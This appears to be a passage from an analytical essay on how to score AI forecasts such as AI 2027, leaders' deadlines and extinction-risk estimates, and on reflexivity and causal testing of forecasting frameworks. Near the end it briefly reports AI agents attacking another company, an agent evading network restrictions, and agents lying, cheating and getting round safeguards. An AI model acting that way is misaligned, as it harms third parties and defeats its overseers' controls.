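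One enthusiast's forecast has failed. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau thought it 60% likely that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. Martin Hairer, a sceptic who won a Fields Medal in 2014, told a student in early 2026 that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". He said in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had not seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the remark. But the unit distance proof appeared about three months later, and it contained an idea that other mathematicians wanted to use.

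### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team graded its scenario by estimating how fast each quantity had moved relative to the prediction. A pace of 1 means on schedule. At a pace of 0.65, progress that takes six months in the scenario takes about nine in reality.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65%, averaged over categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which it considers less important than what AI systems can do. It seems to have chosen in good faith, since the higher figures would have made it look better, but the choice of averaging method alone changes the grade by up to 19 points.

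One grade depends on what counts as the original forecast. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph the team published at the time, which contained an error. A scorer who uses forecasts as first recorded has to use 0.66, because readers saw the graph, but 1.04 is more informative about how good the model was.

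In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, after changing its grading method. It removed the older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. It also split its estimate of how much AI speeds up research into a public and an internal figure. The higher grade may well reflect faster progress, but readers can't tell how much of the rise comes from the new method.

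The team judged the scenario's predictions about people more harshly. It named public attention to AI as its biggest error, although it suspects that the survey it chose is a poor measure. It also called the mid-2026 section, in which China concentrates its AI projects and chips, "more of a miss". Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast. By Todd's figures, *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

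Outsiders can misread such grades. A writer at Second Thoughts took a grade of 17% for AI's effect on research speed to mean that the effect was 17% as large as predicted. A member of the team replied that the grade measured the pace of change and was so low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the initial effect.

Todd also calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, and adds that it represents a mode, the single most likely outcome, and not a median. On AXRP, Lifland said that its timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was a year later. The difference between a mode and a median can reverse a grade. Take an invented forecaster who assigns these probabilities to a milestone's arrival:

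| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 48% |

One forecaster's mode for an AI milestone is 2027, and her median is 2031. If the milestone arrives in 2029, her forecast will be two years too early judged by the mode and two years too late judged by the median. A scorer can avoid this problem by using her whole distribution, which gave a 39% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. A scenario gives only one set of dates, so its authors' probabilities are a better test of their skill.

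Scores also depend on who does the grading. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, said of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the next five years that "he got it all right". He immediately listed exceptions, including that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and that a predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that this community's forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". Neither grader fixed a list of questions first, but Alexander names individual forecasts that a reader can check.

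### Company leaders' deadlines

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an outside attempt to grade prominent predictions. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, with one hit and four misses:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI outperforms radiologists by 2021, so training should stop | Miss |
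| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Miss |
| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Miss |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Miss |

The three company leaders on the list therefore missed every time. Todd can still be right that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well, because he considers how late a prediction was, while the ledger counts any prediction that missed its deadline as wrong.

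Suppose a leader gives a 90% chance that AI will do something within six months, a sceptic gives it 5%, and it happens after 15 months. At the six-month deadline, the leader's Brier score is 0.81 and the sceptic's is 0.0025. If they had also forecast the chance of success within two years, and the leader had said 99% and the sceptic 15%, the leader would score 0.0001 and the sceptic 0.72. Scoring only short deadlines will favour cautious people, while longer deadlines favour the leaders as long as the thing eventually happens.

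The ledger is also a small and unusual sample. It records the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. One success in five gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 72%. Its list isn't fixed either, since the AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts on 15 August and 11 three weeks later, though the five verdicts stayed the same. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, checked the verdicts. That makes the grading more independent of the site's owner, but Grok belongs to Musk's company, and Musk is among those it grades. (Its verdict went against him.)

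Some forecasts are hard for anyone to score. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's forecast "mostly false" because AI is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Redwood Research's checkable version of Anthropic's "powerful AI" prediction should be easier to judge. If early 2027 passes without such a system, Redwood's 6% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004.

### Jobs and growth

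Sceptics have a better record on the economy than on benchmarks. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026), Hanania argued that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, which makes the absence of rapid economic growth and mass job losses more puzzling. Todd agrees that AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger (2026) calls the evidence on AI's economic effects mixed and notes that some recent research finds signs of adjustment in the labour market.

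Sceptics deserve only partial credit for this, because most other forecasters expected the same. Todd himself wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". A question that every group answers correctly doesn't affect the ranking. Only a longer-range question on which the groups gave different probabilities could show that the sceptics understand the economy better.

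Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how a prediction about capability can turn into one about jobs. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better than them within five years. The ledger's measure for this forecast is the number of radiologists, which rose by 17% in the United States between 2014 and 2023. In an interview reported by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. He maintains that AI is now taking over the interpretation of scans. If he is right, this is happening later than he predicted, but he was still wrong about the direction of employment.

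The overall ranking of communities therefore depends on how many questions of each kind a scorer includes. For example, an enthusiast might give a benchmark result a 90% chance and a large rise in unemployment 60%, while a sceptic gives them 20% and 5%. If AI achieves the benchmark result and unemployment stays low, the enthusiast scores better on the first question and the sceptic on the second.

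| Questions in the set | Enthusiast's average Brier score | Sceptic's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, one economic | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| One benchmark, four economic | 0.29 | 0.13 |

With these numbers, the sceptic wins whenever the set has at least two economic questions for every benchmark question. Benchmark questions are quick and inexpensive to resolve, so they make up most of the published comparisons. As long as benchmark scores keep rising faster than most people predict, those comparisons will tend to favour people who expect fast progress. Someone choosing a forecaster to advise on unemployment should give the economic questions more weight, even though they are fewer and take longer to resolve.

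## Deciding whether a framework caused the difference in accuracy

Suppose that people who extend METR's trend score better on next year's AI questions than people who start from base rates. The framework may have helped, but they may also know more about AI or spend longer on each question, or AI progress may have happened to follow the trend that year. To attribute the difference to the framework, an analyst has to estimate how accurate the same people would have been without it.

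Nobody can observe this directly, because a person can't answer a question both with a framework and without it. An ordinary comparison between members of a community and outsiders mixes two quantities:

members' score − outsiders' score = effect of the framework + difference that would have existed anyway

In an invented example, members have a Brier score of 0.20 and outsiders have 0.28, where lower is better. If the members would have scored 0.22 without the framework, it improved their score by 0.02, and the other 0.06 of the gap comes from other differences between the two groups. If they would have scored 0.17 without it, the framework made their forecasts worse, even though they still beat the outsiders.

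### Four designs

Researchers could estimate the missing score in several ways, which this table lists from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What the analyst compares | Main weakness | Tried for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | People who learn the framework by lot and people who don't | Both groups face the same run of events | Apparently not |
| Before and after | The same people before and after they adopt it | The questions change too | Records exist, but nobody seems to have scored them this way |
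| Matched groups | Members and outsiders with similar knowledge, effort and past accuracy | Matching misses traits that nobody measured | Only with unmatched groups |
| Framework alone | Forecasts that follow mechanically from the framework, on record before the outcome | It tests the framework's rule, not its effect on people | Partly |

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to probability training, but nobody seems to have tested a framework for forecasting AI progress this way. AI Impacts randomly assigns question wordings, not frameworks. Such a trial would be quite easy to run. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people without settled views, teach half of them to extend capability trends and half to start from base rates, give everyone the same facts, and score their forecasts a year later.

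The result would still be hard to interpret. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but the analyst can test their forecasts against only one course of events. If AI progress is fast that year, the trend group will be more accurate on nearly every question. Doubling the number of forecasters would make the analyst more confident in that year's result, but wouldn't help show whether the trend group would also be more accurate in a year of slow progress.

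A before-and-after comparison needs a control group, because some years are easier to forecast than others. Suppose that adopters' average score improves from 0.25 to 0.18, while people who never adopt the framework improve from 0.24 to 0.20 on the same questions. The estimated effect is then

(0.18 − 0.25) − (0.20 − 0.24) = −0.03

Even this may overstate how much the framework helped. People often look for a new approach after a bad miss, and if the miss was partly bad luck, their next scores would have improved anyway.

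In fields where researchers can't assign people to groups, they have usually used matching, which compares people who are similar in other ways. Published comparisons of AI forecasters have set superforecasters against experts, or people with short timelines against people with long ones, without matching them on knowledge or effort. But if a framework improves forecasts by leading people to read more about AI, matching people on how much they have read would remove part of the framework's effect.

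The closest thing to a test of a framework alone comes from the persuasion tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Such a simple rule leaves little room to choose its forecast after the results are known. *AI 2027* is harder to test this way because its team had several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's post introducing the scenario, Scott Alexander explained that the scenario kept the 2027 date after Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved, partly because it "would be annoying to change", and suggested reading it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. A fair test would have needed everyone to agree on one date, or one distribution, as the framework's forecast.

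### Obstacles to a fair test

Most AI questions depend on how fast the field is moving in general. If the outcomes of ten benchmark questions correlate at 0.6, the formula for independent judgments gives them the weight of about 1.6 questions. This makes all but the largest effects nearly impossible to detect. Suppose a framework improves Brier scores by 0.02, which is about what probability training achieved, and that the gap between two groups' scores typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next. For the improvement to be twice its standard error, an analyst needs

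(2 × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 400 independent questions

At ten correlated questions a year, that would take more than 250 years, even if each year were independent of the last. An improvement of 0.1 would take about ten years.

Few frameworks stay the same for that long. The AI Futures Project published a new model on 31 December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April and August 2026. Some of the August changes weren't responses to missed forecasts. For example, the team had been assuming that AI research now moves at about the speed human researchers would manage alone. As AI began to speed up research, this assumption would have made the model predict an Automated Coder too soon, so the team removed it. The change was reasonable, but if the December model's dates turn out wrong, its creators can truthfully reply that they no longer use it. An analyst can keep scoring each old version as it stood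 and separately score the group's current forecasts. The second score measures the group's judgement, including when to change models, and can't be credited to any one framework.

Readers also tend to hear about a framework because it has already succeeded. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the next five years became famous after much of it came true. If 200 people had written such essays, and each had a one-in-50 chance of looking that good by luck, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did. One in 50 may be too high, since the essay made many specific claims. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's approach because people were paying attention to it before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers can also reduce this selection effect by collecting predictions regardless of how they turned out. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions,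 which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions".

Company staff present a different difficulty, because they acquire inside information and their colleagues' framework at the same time. The AI Futures Project dates Claude Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026, but its deployment inside Anthropic to 24 February. For six weeks, Anthropic's staff could therefore forecast the spring's benchmark scores with a model that most outsiders had never used. These invented Brier scores show how an analyst could go wrong:

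| | Without the framework | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Inside information as well | 0.18 | 0.16 |

An insider who has both the framework and the inside evidence scores 0.09 better than an outsider who has neither, but the framework accounts for only 0.01 or 0.02 of that difference. Real insiders nearly always have both, so scores for people who have only one are hard to find. Comparing only forecasts made after 7 April would help, because outsiders had some of the same evidence by then, though the staff may already have been using the next model.

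Finally, a framework that improves forecasts for next year may not improve forecasts for 2050. The persuasion tournament found no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their views of long-term risks. This doesn't show whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy, because the long-range questions haven't resolved. The 38 resolved questions were also a rough measure of skill, and random errors in that measure would make any real correlation look weaker. Still, nobody can currently use the short-range scores to choose between a forecaster who fears extinction from AI and one who doesn't.

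The tournament's designers anticipated this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The tournament's questions for 2030 should at least show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight.

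### When a forecast changes the outcome

All of these designs assume that forecasts don't affect the outcome. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI progress may change what it predicts, because investors, researchers and governments read it. A randomised trial can't remove this effect, called reflexivity, because a published forecast that changes AI progress changes it for both groups. The analyst then also has to estimate what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast, which is a second unobservable quantity.

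The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of a belief that makes itself true. If enough customers believe that a healthy bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails (retold in Jedlička, 2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*). A group of European scholars developed a similar idea for new technologies, which they call the sociology of expectations. Harro van Lente worked on it in the early 1990s, and *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on it.

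As Barkett summarises their argument, promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody has shown that the product is useful. AGI fits this description better than most technologies.

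Moore's law is the best-known case. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Over the next decade, the old rate would have produced a 1,024-fold increase and the new one a 32-fold increase, but people call both Moore's law. Mollick (2006) describes its history as a sequence of related laws, so part of its reputation for accuracy comes from revising the prediction.

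Another part comes from the industry's efforts to keep up with Moore's law. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, chip-making came to depend on many organisations that couldn't fully see each other's plans, including equipment vendors, universities and research consortia. They needed a shared target because a firm designing a machine for chips four years away had to know how small their features would be. It could take that size from Moore's law, as the other firms were doing. The industry wrote the law into its official technology roadmaps. Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew that they would fall behind if they left the curve.

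Someone who scored Moore's forecast in 1995 would have found it very accurate, but couldn't have said how much of the accuracy came from foresight. Without the forecast as a target, firms might have improved chips nearly as fast, or much more slowly. The target would also have failed if engineers had run out of ways to shrink components. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* credits the progress to engineers' ingenuity and market incentives, and treats the law as neither inevitable nor a mere wish.

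### Money that follows the forecast

Several writers argued in 2025 and 2026 that forecasts of AGI work in the same way. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time "deep hype". Ordinary hype runs out when a product disappoints people, but a promise about the distant future is almost impossible to check now, so it can keep attracting attention and venture capital for years. He points out that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round ever by a private technology start-up without an agreed definition of AGI or proof that it is possible. Sarma and colleagues say more cautiously that optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent and "may accelerate development".

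Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much investment their promises caused. Investors also had other reasons to fund AI companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, and a company growing that fast could probably raise money without mentioning AGI. The paper's argument also fits vague promises better than dated forecasts, because a forecast like "AGI by 2027" can fail in public, which would be bad for anyone who had raised money on it.

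The main reply is that investment alone can't make a method work. Sarma and colleagues rate computing power as one of the more reliable signals of progress, but note that it is necessary for capability and not sufficient. A rough calculation shows what money can and can't do. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times more effective compute than today's systems, that better hardware and algorithms together multiply effective compute by four each year, and that spending doubles each year. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year, and

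years = log₁₀(10,000) / log₁₀(8) = 4.4

If excitement about AGI makes spending triple each year instead, growth is twelvefold a year and AGI takes 3.7 years, so the forecast has brought it forward by about nine months. But if current methods can't produce AGI at any scale, as Yann LeCun believes, spending more on them doesn't bring it closer. This objection limits the argument without refuting it, because some of the money may pay for research into other methods. Reflexivity can plausibly move the date of AGI by months or a few years, but it can't explain why AGI would be possible.

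### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can help cause what it predicts, or it can lead people to prevent it. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, warns of both. If people trust a forecast of disaster, they could give up or grab what they can, which would help bring the disaster about. Or they might act to prevent it, then lose trust in the platform because the forecast turned out to be wrong, even though it had helped them avoid the disaster.

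Jedlička thinks writers on AI risk pay too little attention to resistance. He examines two scenarios in which AI gradually takes over human institutions, and finds that their feedback loops only make things worse and that nobody organises, strikes or votes to stop the takeover. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI. This break could come before superhuman AI exists, and might redirect or reverse AI development. He draws on historical analogies that he calls mainly heuristic, so the paper makes resistance plausible without showing how strong it would be.

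Events in 2026 gave the idea some support. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and proposals for pacing American AI development in August, so they were predicting an Automated Coder while also trying to slow the companies that would build it. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

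These pauses are weak evidence that forecasts are self-defeating. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked another company and after an agent evaded network restrictions, and it might have paused even if nobody had published a timeline. Years of warnings may have made the company more willing to stop, but we can't tell from the sequence of events. A two-week pause is also much shorter than the uncertainty in any AGI forecast. But a long pause imposed by governments could make a good technical forecast look several years too early.

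### Forecasts with a condition attached

The AI Futures Project now deals with this by making its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. In August 2026 the group admitted that it hadn't previously been clear about this. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. A scorer who uses the group's older medians therefore can't be sure whether they allowed for such delays.

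The condition separates a technical question from a political one, which is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene. *Save 2050* recommends similar wording, of the form "if no action is taken, then ...", because it doesn't sound like fate. But readers have to restore the missing part themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives an Automated Coder a 50% chance by mid-2028 if nobody slows development and 20% if somebody does, and thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. Her overall probability is

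0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%

Anyone who quotes her 50% as the chance that it will happen overstates her view by 12 percentage points.

Scoring also becomes harder. If a slowdown occurs, the condition fails and the forecast should not count. But development is almost always at least slightly slower than it could be, so a forecaster whose predicted date passes without the milestone can nearly always blame a pause, a regulation or an electricity shortage. If the milestone arrives early, she will want the forecast to count. An evaluator should decide in advance how large a delay cancels the forecast. For short pauses, it may be simpler to extend the deadline by the length of the pause.

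Even an honest scorer with clear rules will end up with a biased sample, because fast progress is more likely to alarm people into slowing it. Suppose that the technology is equally likely to allow fast or slow progress. Governments step in 60% of the time if progress is fast and 10% of the time if it is slow. Among the cases where nobody steps in, the share with fast progress is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

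A forecaster who correctly gave the technology a 50% chance of allowing fast progress would look too optimistic about AI, because cases of fast progress would tend to drop out of the scoring. The scorer could correct for this with a good estimate of how governments respond to fast progress, but that estimate would require another forecast.

### Whether governments should act on the numbers

Nobody can yet show which framework improves long-range forecasts, so governments have to decide whether to use those forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say governments shouldn't use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to researchers making such estimates or companies using them. But they say a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine,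 especially when the limits burden some people more than others. For example, a ban on openly releasing powerful AI models would most affect people who build on such models.

A forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic by reasoning from similar events, as a car insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. But no past event is much like extinction by AI. She can learn very little from the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

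She could instead calculate the risk from a theory that both of them trust. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They use records of thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no such theory for technical progress and politics, so the forecaster has only her own judgement. In the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

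A good record on other questions might still be a reason to trust her. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so her exaggeration affects only one question in 100, and only slightly. If her minimum is ε, the number of questions needed to show that she is the worse forecaster is of the order of

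1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score

With a minimum of 1%, that means about a hundred million or a trillion questions. They conclude that nobody can detect when a forecaster systematically exaggerates rare dangers.

The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the thought experiment answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough under either score. Large exaggerations would take fewer questions to detect. If one forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers and none of them happened, her own forecasts would have implied only a 5% chance of that result. But there aren't 300 independent dangers that resemble extinction by AI, so the objection about similar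 cases still stands, and the objection about scoring mostly depends on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of her range. Tournaments on long-range risks reward people for predicting each other's answers, so published medians may anchor later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

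The size of a risk estimate matters if a government multiplies it by the harm. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. If the government also counts everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny risk outweighs all other concerns, and they compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them.

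Their critics have some good points. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be so uncertain about the risk and yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. He argued that if policies must be worth having when the risk is low, they should also be worth having when it is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people see who predicts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios. That is a strong argument for using probabilities to forecast milestones, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

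Another commenter argued that the effect of safety work on AI risk is hard to isolate, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid by asking what would happen if nobody tried to deflect it, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A forecast of the risk "without safety work" describes a situation no company would choose, and a forecast that includes safety work doesn't show how much more of it would help.

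Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but she defends part of their position in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026). She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours and the impression that a defendant looks shifty, even though a perfectly rational observer would give them some weight. Science has similarly strict rules about evidence, and they make it slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. But the rules also let people who start from very different assumptions eventually agree on a body of facts, and they protect people from each other's biases.

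She therefore felt more sympathy for the essay than most people who share her fears. She guesses that if governments relaxed the link between policy and established science, they would be much more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI safety rules. But she strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, and thinks there is a serious chance that these cautious norms will "get us killed", because AI is changing faster than anyone can study it. METR's trial of AI coding tools from early 2025 found that they slowed experienced programmers down. When her colleagues tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because participants left or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI.

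Arrhenius is a less helpful example than he seems, because people remember him for being right and nobody keeps a comparable list of scientists whose alarming speculations came to nothing. He also had a physical theory of how carbon dioxide traps heat, so his estimate was closer to the asteroid calculation than to a guess about superintelligence. Cotra's point about speed doesn't depend on him, though. A rule that worked fairly well for a problem that took a century to develop could fail for one that takes ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say in their essay how long governments could safely wait for better evidence.

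Cotra hopes they won't have to wait long. Researchers once argued about whether people would build AI agents at all, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and people now do all three. Thousands of public examples show agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She expects the evidence to remain much weaker than it is for tobacco or climate change, but thinks scientists could still agree on enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late. A reader asked her how likely that was, since the essay gives no probability.
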